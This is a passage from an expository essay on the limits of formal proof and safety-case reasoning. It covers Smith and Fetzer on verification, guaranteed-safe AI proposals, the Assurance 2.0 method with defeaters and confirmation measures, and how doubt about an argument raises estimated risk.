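Sometimes a formal specification doesn't match what people mean. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) gives the example of a program that should factor a number. Its specification requires that, given C, it produce A and B such that A × B = C. Somebody proves that the program meets the specification, then enters 14 and gets 1 and 14. The programmer adds the condition that neither A nor B may be 1, and the next version, also proved, returns −1 and −14. Both proofs are correct. A single trial exposes each of these mistakes, but the one at Warsaw appeared only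 under an unusual combination of speed, bank and wind.

A claim can also use its terms correctly but assume a narrower environment or a shorter period than the system's actual use. Smith once saw a traffic light turn green for the crossing traffic while a slow tractor was still halfway across the junction. The timing was presumably fine for cars. In an example that Graydon takes from Hawkins and colleagues, the safety case for an insulin pump relies on the pump's design document, so it must address the possibility that patients will alter the pump. Hawkins and colleagues answer that these patients are generally responsible and that nobody has reported any tampering. That might be good evidence for the first group of patients but poor evidence ten years later, when many others use the pump.

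Michael Jackson adds that a new system often changes its environment. His E therefore has to describe the world as it will be after installation, and traffic patterns and human habits, for example, are hard to predict. A description based on a careful survey before installation could become false within a year.

Finally, a claim can leave out a kind of harm. Gleirscher and Kugele discuss a warehouse robot that could hit people, fall down stairs or drop valuable goods. They point out that such a robot can kill somebody without any component failing, if nobody designed it to stop early enough for moving obstacles. A proof that no component failure leads to a collision would not rule out that death. The braking locks at Warsaw had a similar weakness, because they guarded against braking too early but could delay braking too long.

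### Smith, Fetzer and the verification researchers

Smith developed his argument for a conference on accidental nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland detected the rising moon on radar and reported it as a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The officers on duty doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

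Smith argues that a proof of correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Before programmers write a specification or a program, they have to model the part of the world they are dealing with, and the model leaves things out. The designers at Thule used a model in which strong radar echoes came from missiles, and it left out the moon. A proof compares the program with the specification, but both were based on this model, so the proof would have succeeded despite the omission. Smith wanted computer scientists to call such a result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

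Logicians have studied the relationship between the program and the model in detail, but he thought there was no theory of the relationship between the model and the world. A simulation doesn't solve this problem, because programmers build it from a model too. He puts more trust in long experience with a system in its real setting, but nobody could get that experience with a system for fighting a nuclear war.

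Part of this argument is very hard to dispute. A proof based on a model that omits the moon cannot show that the moon is harmless. Smith's broader prediction, that there will always be "another moon-rise", seems to hold better in some fields than in others. Once someone thinks of the moon, the designers can add it to the model. Smith acknowledges that models do better in areas such as warehouse inventories, where people have already settled what the relevant objects are, than in negotiations or war. Ladkin (1996), responding to Smith in *Limiting Program Verification*, shared his concern about such failures. He noted that some known computer failures came from ordinary carelessness, while others were so subtle that only experience revealed them. More careful modelling could prevent many of the failures caused by carelessness.

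Michael Jackson was less pessimistic about connecting a model with the world. He advised engineers to build their descriptions from a small set of basic terms for things people can recognise reliably, and to define all other terms from those. "Flight" is a poor basic term for an airline system, for example, because it is unclear whether a cancelled flight is still a flight. This method gives only an approximation, but it leaves fewer places where the symbols can fail to match the world.

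The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different problem in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He argued that proofs apply to abstract things such as algorithms, whose properties follow from definitions. Running a program on a computer causes physical events, and people can learn how a physical machine will behave only from observation. A proof therefore cannot guarantee what will happen when the program runs. Fetzer was arguing against the kind of view expressed by Tony Hoare, one of the founders of the field, who wrote in 1969 that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

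Ten verification researchers replied in an angry joint letter in 1989, complaining mainly that Fetzer had attacked a promise that people in the field did not make, since they knew that their proofs were about mathematical models. Hoare's sentence does sound like such a promise, but he wrote in the same paper that confidence in the results depends on the compiler, the hardware and the reliability of the electronics. The two sides seem to have disagreed less about what a proof can establish than about whether the word "verification" misled outsiders. The second question matters for safety cases because an outsider may have to decide whether to accept one.

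Warsaw shows the difference between the arguments of Fetzer and Smith, who are often cited together. Fetzer worried that the physical machine might not behave as the program's text implies. Smith worried that the designers' model might not match the world outside the machine. At Warsaw the braking system apparently did what its designers had specified, but their model did not match the conditions outside the machine. Better hardware testing would help with Fetzer's problem but not with Smith's.

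### Provably safe AI

Some AI researchers want to go beyond testing and prove limits on what a powerful AI system can do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out this approach, which has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The approach corresponds closely to Michael Jackson's formula, with the world model as E, the safety specification as R, and the system's own behaviour in place of S.

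Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The specification is that no power line carries more than its rated load, and the world model contains equations for the lines, power stations and customers. A proof shows that the AI keeps every line within its limit. A year later, thousands of households have bought batteries that all start charging when the price drops. The equations don't include these batteries, so a line overloads even though the proof is correct. The specification might also be the wrong one. The AI could protect the lines by repeatedly cutting off a hospital's power, unless the specification ruled that out.

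This approach does avoid one of the mistakes at Warsaw. Its specification concerns effects in the world, so a developer cannot satisfy it just by proving something about the program's internal variables. However, the world model has to cover everything relevant between the AI's outputs and the possible harm. This may be feasible for an elevator or a grid. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, the model would have to include how those people react.

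Andrew Dickson made this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argued that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world, and that researchers can at best expect guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behaviour over short periods. Proving safety against the most serious threats would require models of biology or human society, which he argued are far from precise enough. His argument is close to Smith's, with the added problem that a capable AI might do things no modeller had considered.

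Supporters of guaranteed safety have several answers. A world model need not be complete if it is cautious. Where the modellers are unsure how the world will respond, they can allow for a range of responses and require the proof to cover all of them. Developers can also restrict the AI to a narrow task, or monitor its surroundings and switch to a simpler backup controller if the world stops matching the model. These measures would make the guarantee more useful, but a cautious model covers only the uncertainties that somebody has included, and a range wide enough to be safe may leave the AI unable to do anything worthwhile.

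Monitoring has a similar limit. At Warsaw, a monitor that checked only the shock absorbers would have detected no fault, since the left one was not compressed. The radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, read zero or two feet throughout the nine-second delay. A monitor that compared the two readings could have detected the conflict, but only if its designers had already suspected that an aircraft might be on the runway without enough weight on both legs.

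AI is also making proofs easier to produce. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues gave language models formal specifications and asked for programs with machine-checked proofs. The models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and on 27% in the proof language Lean. Because the specifications were supplied, the scores don't measure whether a model can tell when one is wrong. If proofs become easy to produce, developers will be able to prove far more claims about their systems, and reviewers should spend more of their time asking whether those are the claims the decision needs.

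## When are the premises well enough supported?

A reviewer who has accepted the top claim as the right one and checked the logic must still judge whether to believe the premises. Assurance 2.0, a method of building and assessing safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) proposed and have since revised several times, sets the strictest current standard. A case counts as sound only if its assessors have searched hard for reasons to doubt every premise and are confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision.

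### How Assurance 2.0 works

Authors build the argument from only five kinds of step. In the furnace case they could look like this:

- Concretion makes a vague claim precise. "The furnace is safe" becomes "every hazard to the people who work in the factory is under control".
- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here one subclaim for overheating and one for gas build-up.
- Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about another. A claim about the controller that engineers tested becomes a claim about the controller they installed.
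- Calculation works out a figure from other figures, such as the total time to shut down from the delays of the sensor and the valve.
- Evidence incorporation connects a claim to test records or some other observation.

Every step needs a written explanation of why it works, and the reasoning steps should be deductive. Most of them need a side-claim to achieve this, such as the premise that the furnace has no third hazard. If W is the side-claim, S₁ to Sₙ are the subclaims and C is the claim above them, each reasoning step has the form

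W ∧ S₁ ∧ … ∧ Sₙ → C

which means that C is true if the side-claim and all the subclaims are true.

Reviewers and developers then attach defeaters to whatever they doubt. A reviewer might write "the hazard analysis ignored exhaust gases" and attach it to the side-claim. The side-claim then counts as unsupported, and so does everything that depends on it, including the top claim. The side-claim doesn't count as false, because a gap in the analysis doesn't prove that there is a third hazard. If the engineers investigate and find that the reviewer is right, they have to change the argument or the furnace. If the reviewer is wrong, they record why, so that later reviewers with the same worry can read the answer.

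The engineers may also decide that a doubt is correct but too small to matter, and leave it as a residual doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby allow this only if the risk of having misjudged the doubt is below some threshold, and they also want the residual doubts counted. For example, a program that searches software for errors may leave some questions for people to settle by hand, and ten such judgements might be acceptable when a hundred would not be.

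The supporting software, Clarissa/ASCE, treats each step as sound unless somebody attaches a defeater to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, say they preferred this to a tick box for reviewers because a defeater can include a reason and its own investigation. But a step nobody has read then looks the same as one everybody has approved. A regulator who uses the tool should probably also ask for a record of who examined which steps.

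Assurance 2.0 also assumes that developers understand almost completely how their system works. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers may be unable to gain this understanding of systems that use machine learning, which lack the kind of design that would give engineers reasons to believe a safety claim.

### Where indefeasibility comes from

The word "indefeasible" comes from the theory of knowledge. Philosophers often defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published two short counterexamples in 1963. In one, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job they have both applied for, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job himself, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket too. His belief was justified and true, but most people would not say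 that he knew it.

A safety case can be right by luck in the same way. For example, the furnace may leak carbon monoxide, but a fan that the safety case never mentions clears the gas. The engineers are then right that every hazard is under control, and a careful hazard analysis justifies their belief, but the belief is not knowledge.

In 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson proposed that knowledge is undefeated justified true belief. Roughly, this means that no truth would destroy the believer's justification if the believer learned it. Smith's belief fails this test because it is true that Jones will not get the job. The engineers' belief fails because it is true that the furnace leaks carbon monoxide.

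The condition as stated is too strong, as Lehrer and Paxson showed with an example that Rushby retells. A witness sees Tom Grabit steal a book from the library. Unknown to the witness, Tom's mother has said that Tom was away and that his identical twin was in the library. Hearing this would make the witness doubt what they saw. But the mother has dementia, Tom has no twin, and he did steal the book. It seems that the witness knew all along that Tom stole it, so a misleading truth, such as the fact that his mother said this, should not count against that knowledge. Philosophers still disagree about how to exclude such cases.

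Rushby departs from the philosophers here, arguing that engineers want well-justified beliefs and have no interest in badly justified ones that happen to be true. That seems right as an aim, but engineers have a practical reason to worry about beliefs that are true only by luck. If the factory decides to remove the fan to save electricity, nobody who consults the safety case will find a reason to object.

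### What changes when engineers use the idea

The philosophers' condition covers all truths, known or unknown, so a belief that meets it must be true. If the belief were false, its denial would be one of those truths, and anyone who learned it would have to give the belief up.

In practice, Rushby's condition covers only the new information that assessors can imagine. Assessors can check this weaker condition, unlike one that covers all truths, but a false belief can meet it. For example, if there is no fan and nobody thinks of carbon monoxide, the furnace case meets the condition even though the workers are breathing the gas.

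The result also depends on who is imagining the objections. A team that knows little about combustion will run out of objections more easily than a team with a combustion chemist. The furnace case might be indefeasible until a chemist joins the team and then lose that status, although the furnace has not changed. A good review ought to work like this, but the word "indefeasible" suggests something more permanent.

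Bloomfield and Rushby have changed their standard for when premises are well enough supported. In their 2020 paper, they wrote that indefeasibility is lost "when there may be doubts that we do not know about". No case could pass that test if assessors took it literally, because there may always be such doubts. By 2024, they required assessors to be confident that no remaining doubt could change the decision. A case can pass this test, but whether it does depends partly on how confident the assessors are.

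Rushby expects the objection that nobody can think of all the "unknown unknowns". His answer is that the standard is valuable because it is so demanding, and that reviewers can search for defeaters systematically. He borrows part of his scheme from the philosopher John Pollock:

- A rebutting defeater contradicts a claim, for instance with a report that the controller once failed to shut the furnace down.
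- An undercutting defeater denies that the claim follows from its support, for instance because two hazards could occur together.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence or a subclaim, for instance because the thermometer in the tests was faulty.

Rushby also distinguishes limited evidence from worthless evidence. Thirty thousand tests cover only some of the situations that the controller will meet, which leaves doubt that engineers can gradually reduce by running more tests. If they tested the wrong version of the controller, more tests of that version would not help. He calls this second problem "noetic" defeat and requires engineers to eliminate it, while they only have to manage the doubt left by limited evidence.

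He hopes this approach would lead reviewers to reject cases like those behind the Fukushima nuclear accident, where he thinks the assessment of hazards was inappropriate, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. It might well, because a determined critic could have raised the relevant dangers in advance. It offers less protection against a danger that nobody has experienced.

A good track record would give reviewers a better reason for confidence than their own failure to think of objections. Rushby points to airliner software. As of 2020, he knew of no catastrophic failure of a civil aircraft that anyone had attributed to software approved at the highest level of the DO-178 guidelines. He believes the 737 MAX's flight-control software met its requirements and that the requirements were wrong. This record is impressive, but it belongs to an older process that checks only whether software meets its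 requirements. Assurance 2.0 is too new to have a comparable record.

### Should every step be deductive?

Engineers could write the step from the list of hazards to the conclusion in at least three ways:

- Deductive: we have identified all the hazards, and every identified hazard is under control, so every hazard is under control.
- Inductive: we analysed the hazards adequately, and every identified hazard is under control, so every hazard is probably under control.
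- Defeasible: we analysed the hazards adequately, and every identified hazard is under control, so presumably every hazard is under control, unless we missed one.

Rushby (2015), in *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments*, gives two main reasons for insisting on the deductive form. One is that reviewers can check deductive steps one at a time, which matters because safety cases are too large for anyone to grasp as a whole. A reviewer who meets an inductive step has to ask whether its gap is harmless or whether another part of the case fills it, and answering may mean reading that part.

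The other reason is that nobody can estimate the size of the gap. Rushby argues that any reasonable inductive step would become deductive if its author added some missing premise. Leaving that premise out would be irresponsible if the author knew anything about it, so the author must know nothing about it and cannot estimate how much doubt it brings.

This argument seems too quick, because engineers can know how often a method misses hazards without knowing which hazard it has missed this time. Suppose a factory owner has used the same method of hazard analysis on 50 furnaces, and two later turned out to have a hazard it had missed. The owner could then put the chance of a missed hazard in the next furnace at roughly 4%. Rushby himself lists a method's "historical effectiveness" among the evidence for a side-claim. If this evidence can support the side-claim in a deductive step, it can also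 measure the gap in an inductive one.

Graydon objects to the deductive form more directly. He considers the premise that somebody identified hazards adequately. Replacing it with "all hazards have been identified" would make the argument deductive, he notes, but would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction". The engineers still have the same hazard analysis, and it supports the new premise only as well as it supported the old conclusion.

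Rushby replies that moving the doubt is "not a trick". When authors may use inductive steps, they don't have to justify how close each step comes to being deductive. With a deductive step, they have to state that their list is complete and defend that claim with evidence about the method, its past results and the care they took. Rushby accepts that the overall argument remains inductive, since all the uncertainty is now in the assessment of the evidence. He and Graydon therefore agree about the logic but disagree about whether moving a doubt makes it easier to deal with.

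A similar dispute exists in the philosophy of science. A metal bar expands in proportion to the rise in its temperature, but only if nothing rigid encases it, nobody is hammering one end flat, and so on. Carl Hempel argued that nobody can finish such a list of provisos. If so, even a law of physics supports its predictions only inductively, and safety engineers can hardly expect to do better. Rushby answers that engineers need only a list that works for their particular system in its setting, and that they can offer evidence that this list is complete. This answer helps much more in a narrow, stable setting, like the inside of a furnace, than on a public road.

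Toulmin's followers see no need to list every exception. In his best-known example, Harry was born in Bermuda, so presumably he is a British subject, unless both his parents were foreigners or he has become an American citizen. Many researchers in informal logic, the study of everyday argument, accept such steps as good reasoning even though new information could overturn them. One of them, Trudy Govier, coined the name "natural language deductivism" to criticize people who treat every ordinary argument as an attempt at deduction. Bloomfield and Rushby have adopted the name "with pride" and reply that a safety case is not an ordinary argument.

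The defeasible form lets authors assert only what their evidence supports. If carbon monoxide turns out to be a hazard they missed, they can withdraw the conclusion without having to admit that a premise was false. But the form gives reviewers no fixed standard for a good enough step, and an author can write "unless we missed one" without looking very hard for hazards. The deductive form gives reviewers a single test for every step, but it makes engineers sign statements like "we have identified all the hazards", which no analysis can fully support. A manager may take such a statement as fact.

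In practice the positions are closer than they sound. Rushby advises authors to treat their steps as inductive while developing the case and to make them deductive by the end. Even then, Bloomfield and Rushby ask only that the reasoning be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary", and authors can mark the remaining inductive steps as assumptions or residual doubts. For a list of hazards, the side-claim seems worth writing because it gives reviewers a specific claim to challenge. It is more honest to use the defeasible form when the list of exceptions has no end.

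### What somebody measured and what the claim needs

Assurance 2.0 brings evidence into the argument in two steps. Authors first state what somebody measured, then argue from this to a claim that is useful for the case. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a well-known story from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where to add armour to its aircraft, and asked its Statistical Research Group in New York. It had examined many damaged planes that had come back from fighting:

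| Section of plane | Bullet holes per square foot |
|---|---|
| Engine | 1.11 |
| Fuselage | 1.73 |
| Fuel system | 1.55 |
| Rest of plane | 1.80 |

The statistician Abraham Wald recommended putting armour where the planes had the fewest holes, rather than on the fuselage, which had the most of the three named parts. The figures came only from planes that had survived. If enemy fire hit all parts of a plane about equally, the low figure for engines suggests that many planes with damaged engines never came back.

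The mistake was to move from a claim about damage to a claim about survival without noticing. Bloomfield and Rushby correct it by restating the measured claim as "the fuselage is the part of the plane that can survive heaviest damage", but nobody measured that either. A measured claim more faithful to their own method would be that the fuselage had the most holes among the named parts of the planes that returned. The assumption that enemy fire hit all parts about equally would then become a side-claim, and a reviewer could ask whether gunners had aimed at the engines.

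The furnace engineers could make the same mistake with their tests. The measured claim "The controller passed 30,000 tests" is not enough to support a useful claim about reliability. Bloomfield and Rushby point out, in a similar example, that almost any system will eventually pass a given number of tests if nobody counts the failures. If the engineers had thrown away the records of failed tests, they would have looked only at the survivors, as the Air Force did. The measured claim should therefore state that the controller passed 30,000 tests in succession and that there were no other failures.

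### How much the evidence adds

A natural way to express how well evidence E supports a useful claim C is P(C | E), the probability that an assessor gives to C after seeing E. But this probability can be high even if the evidence is weak. In an example with invented figures, Rushby calculates that a system is 99.49% likely to be correct once it has passed its tests. But his starting assumptions imply that the system was already about 98.5% likely to be correct before testing, and a faulty system would pass the tests about one time in three.

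Assurance 2.0 therefore asks assessors to consider confirmation measures, which show how much the evidence changes a belief. The measure named after the economist John Maynard Keynes compares the probability of the claim after and before:

Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

The measure is zero if the evidence makes no difference and negative if it counts against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a belief of 0.5 for an assessor who is "neutral" about a claim and 0.9 for one who is "confident". If the evidence moves an assessor from neutral to confident, the ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The logarithm of 1.8 is about 0.26 in base 10, which they appear to use.

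This result is close to the maximum, although they call it "rather lukewarm". Belief can't rise above 1, so even evidence that proved the claim would score only log(1/0.5), or about 0.30, for an assessor whose initial belief was 0.5. The measure is poorly suited to claims that are already likely to be true, as most claims in a finished safety case are.

I. J. Good developed a different measure from his codebreaking work with Alan Turing during the war. It compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false (written ¬C):

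Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | ¬C) ]

By Bayes' theorem, P(E | C) equals P(C | E) × P(E) / P(C), and the same holds with ¬C in place of C. Dividing one expression by the other cancels P(E) and leaves

Good(C, E) = log [ O(C | E) / O(C) ]

where O stands for the odds, P / (1 − P). Good's measure therefore shows how far the evidence shifts the odds. In base 10, the two measures compare as follows:

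| Change in belief | Keynes | Good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 to 0.99 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the remaining doubt from one in ten to one in a hundred. That is a large improvement for a safety claim, but Keynes's measure gives it a very low score. It gives its highest score to the change from 0.01 to 0.1, which leaves the claim probably false. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the measures can rank evidence differently, but expect them to agree when the evidence is strong. The table suggests they should give Good's measure more weight in safety cases.

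To use Good's measure, assessors must also consider whether a bad system could have produced the same evidence. Suppose, for simplicity, that the furnace controller either works perfectly or fails slightly more often than once in 10,000 demands. A perfect controller would pass all 30,000 tests, while the faulty one would pass them all about one time in twenty. Good's measure is then log 20, or 1.3, and an assessor who initially put the probability that the controller is perfect at 0.5 should now put it at about 0.95.

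Bloomfield and Rushby use Keynes's measure to argue that the next piece of evidence should be of a different kind. After so many clean tests, another is no surprise, so engineers should try something like an automated analysis of the code. The advice is good, but Keynes's measure doesn't explain it well here, because once belief has reached 0.95, no further evidence of any kind can score more than about 0.02. Good's measure explains it better. If the controller has a fault that the tests cannot reveal, perhaps because the test rig heats up more slowly than a real furnace, it will pass the next 30,000 tests as surely as a perfect controller would. Those tests could not distinguish the two controllers, but an analysis of the code might.

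Rushby's invented example shows how engineers can improve the tests themselves. The faulty system often passed partly because the test oracle, which engineers use to judge whether a test has succeeded, was unreliable. An oracle is hard to assess directly, so Rushby considered the specification engineers derive it from. When he required high confidence that the specification was testable before testing began, the chance that a faulty system would pass fell from 33% to 13%. On his figures, Good's measure rises from 0.47 to 0.87.

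A high score is not enough to justify a premise. Suppose somebody draws a card from a full pack and reports that it is an ace. The chance that it is the ace of hearts rises from 1 in 52 to 1 in 4, which scores 1.11 on Keynes's measure and 1.23 on Good's. Both scores are higher than either measure gives to the change from 0.5 to 0.9, yet the card is probably not the ace of hearts. If an author accepted the claim anyway, they could validly deduce that the card is red, which the report of an ace does not support. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore require separate support for each part of such a claim, here that the card is an ace and that it is a heart.

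Assessors therefore have to look at the final probability as well as the change. Rushby considers it debatable which of these assessors should use to decide whether to accept a claim, and would leave the decision to human judgement informed by several measures. The probabilities are subjective, and Bloomfield and Rushby are often content for assessors to use terms such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, as long as they consider what they believed beforehand and what else could explain the evidence.

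The method also needs a threshold for how well supported a claim must be before it can serve as a premise. Rushby would let developers of less critical systems use a lower threshold. They could run fewer tests, for example, but they could not drop a subclaim, because the step that relies on it would no longer be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that assessors look for suitable thresholds by trying different numbers. This can show how much a conclusion depends on each guess, but not how much doubt about a gas valve is tolerable when people work next to the furnace.

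## How much does doubt about the argument add to the risk?

Reviewers who accept every premise of a safety case usually still have a little doubt about each, and these doubts accumulate. If a case has 20 independent premises, each with a 0.99 probability of being true, the probability that all of them are true is 0.99^20, or about 0.82. With 100 such premises, it is 0.99^100, or about 0.37, so at least one is probably false.

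Multiplying is correct only if the premises are independent, which means that learning that one is false would not change how likely the others are. Another bound needs no such assumption. If dᵢ is the doubt about premise i, here 0.01, then

P(all premises true) ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

For 20 premises this gives a probability of at least 0.80, which is close to the product. For 100 premises the lower bound is zero. The probability also can't exceed 0.99, because all the premises together can't be more likely to be true than any one of them. So for 100 premises it could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99, depending on how much the errors overlap.

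Errors often have a shared cause. If one careless analyst wrote half of the premises, several may be false at once, so the chance of no errors is higher than the product of the premises' individual probabilities. But a shared cause increases doubt when one piece of evidence is meant to compensate for another's weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give the example of engineers who want to show that a program contains no unreachable code. Tests make them 95% confident, and an automated analysis makes them 90% confident. If the two methods fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5%. If both rely on the same mistaken description of the program, it could be as high as 5%.

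The reviewers' estimates can share an error too. If an overconfident team gives each of 20 premises a 0.99 probability of being true when 0.95 would be right, the chance that all 20 are true is 0.36 instead of 0.82.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) met this problem in a safety case for the claim that an AI system cannot help people carry out cyberattacks. They found that 95% confidence in a fragment with only seven components required 99.3% confidence in each component. They thought this would be very hard to reach, especially for judgements about the future, and expected 95% to be harder still to reach for the complete case.

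However, a false premise doesn't by itself make a system dangerous, as the unmentioned fan in the furnace example showed. The probability that all the premises of a valid argument are true is only a lower limit on the probability that its conclusion is true. To work out the risk, reviewers also need to ask what would happen if the argument were wrong.

### The risk if the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the total probability is

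P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is right and the second is the risk if it is wrong, each weighted by the probability of that case.

Suppose the furnace's safety case puts the yearly risk of an explosion at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and that the risk would be one in a hundred if it were. The first term is 0.000001 × 0.999, or about 1 in a million. The second is 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 11 in a million, of which 10 come from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Halving the claimed risk would only reduce the total to about 10.5 in a million.

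The correction matters most for very small risks. Ord and colleagues note that it might change an estimate of 10% to 10.001%, which nobody would care about. Uncertainty about an argument could in principle lower an estimate, but it almost always raises a very small one, because almost any other figure is higher than, say, one in a billion.

The hardest number to find is the risk given a flaw. In the furnace example, the result changes with it as follows:

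| Risk of an explosion if the argument is flawed | Total risk, per million |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |
| Certain | 1,001 |

A reviewer who cannot estimate this risk can still use the last row as an upper bound, since the total cannot exceed the claimed risk plus the chance of a flaw. *Probing the Improbable* has had some influence in law for this reason. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) draws on it to argue that the upper bound on the risk from a particle collider consists mostly of the chance that the collider's safety assessment is flawed.

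To get below the ceiling, the reviewer could ask how often similar furnaces explode. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same formula, but describe the second risk as the risk "absent this argument". That is easier to estimate than the risk if the argument is wrong, but not quite the same, because someone who learns that the argument is wrong knows more than someone who has never seen it. If the engineers overlooked a gas leak, they may have overlooked other hazards, which would make the risk higher than for the average furnace, but if they only misprinted a figure, the risk may be no higher than they claimed.

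The reviewer must also use one definition of a flaw throughout. If any false premise counts, a case with 100 premises might have a 63% chance of a flaw, but most of these flaws would be harmless. If the risk given a flaw were then 17 in a million, the total would still be 11 in a million. Combining the 63% with the one-in-a-hundred risk that follows a serious flaw would wrongly give a total of over 6,000 in a million.

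### How often expert arguments fail

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues look at other fields. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1–2% of drug administrations involve a wrong dose, even though patients' lives can depend on getting it right. These figures are only a rough guide to safety cases, which have more reviewers than most papers but also far more places where an error could occur.

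Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it could create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One analysis, which took about 30 steps, put the probability below two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

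The safety argument turned out to have a flaw. It relied on the fact that planets and stars have survived natural collisions of the same kind. Five years after the collider started, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, so the survival of their own planet was weaker evidence than it seemed. They corrected the argument and still concluded that the collider was safe, with a risk below one in a trillion per year. This case supports a fairly high estimate of the chance that a safety argument has a flaw, but a low estimate of the risk if it has one.

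Other flaws have caused harm. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 because their model left out lithium-7's contribution. The fallout irradiated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

A second argument that fails independently of the first reduces the danger, even though it could be flawed too. The safety case for black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three layers, and each later layer matters only if the physics behind the previous one is wrong. Physicists argued that such black holes would quickly evaporate, that any that didn't would be unable to lose their electric charge, and that stable, neutral ones would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The charge matters because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from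 space, would have created such black holes too. Those could have been harmless while a collider's were dangerous only if black holes lost their charge quickly.

Ord and colleagues still thought the case incomplete. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, and the chance of a flaw in the argument was as low as one in 10,000, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no substantive argument for a figure that low. They also applied their reasoning to their own work, concluding that even if there is a 90% chance that their correction is mistaken, a reader should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

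### What testing can add

Running the system and counting failures would take too long to settle such doubts about passenger aircraft. Even if 1,000 copies ran at once, the 115,000 years of testing would shrink only to a little over a century. Shorter tests provide very little evidence of safety. Software that fails once in a million hours fails a thousand times more often than aviation allows, but it has a 99% chance of passing a 10,000-hour test.

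Bloomfield and Rushby recommend combining tests with prior confidence, through a method called conservative Bayesian inference. In a simple version, engineers have a probability p that the software has no critical faults and so will never fail critically. If it does have faults, it fails at some unknown rate λ. After n hours without a failure, the probability of another m hours without one is

[p + (1 − p) × e^(−λ(n + m))] / [p + (1 − p) × e^(−λn)]

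The method is conservative because the engineers choose the failure rate λ that gives the worst prediction. This rate is moderate, because software with a very high rate would probably have failed already, and software with a very low one will probably not fail soon.

If p is 0.95, the chance of another n hours without a failure is at least 98.7%, compared with about 50% for engineers who know nothing else about the system. The chance of another 10n hours without a failure is still about 96%. Most of these high probabilities come from the prior confidence, which would keep them at 95% or above even without tests.

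A 5% chance of critical faults is far too high for the whole life of a fleet of aircraft. But at first, regulators only need confidence in the first few months and the first few aircraft. For a period one-tenth as long as the tests, the worst-case chance of no failure is 99.8%. As the aircraft fly without failures, engineers add those hours to n and repeat the calculation for a longer period. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to start. The first passengers' flights then become part of the evidence, which seems defensible only if the early risk is acceptable in itself.

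The prior confidence has to come from the safety argument, so doubts about the argument also affect the result of this method. If reviewers lower p from 0.95 to 0.5, the worst-case chance of a failure in the next n hours rises from 1.3% to 17%. The calculation also assumes that operation resembles the tests, and thousands of test landings in calm weather would not have revealed the problem that occurred at Warsaw.

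### Twelve methods and their results

Many researchers have tried to calculate confidence in a safety argument from the argument's parts. Graydon and his NASA colleague Michael Holloway examined 12 such methods in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Some used Bayesian belief networks, and others used theories of evidence such as Dempster-Shafer theory, which lets an assessor assign belief to "red or yellow" without dividing it between the two colours.

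Graydon and Holloway tested 12 methods by changing some of the inputs in the inventors' published examples and repeating the calculations. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, all 12 could produce implausible results.

One example concerned a system with two hazards. Its safety depended partly on whether the list of hazards was complete, and the method's inventors had put their confidence in this at 85%. The method then gave a confidence of 89.460% that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised the confidence in the list to 99.9%, the result rose only to 89.996%. When they lowered it to 0.01%, meaning the list was almost certainly incomplete, the result was still 86.404%, so a developer could have skipped the hazard analysis with little effect on the final score.

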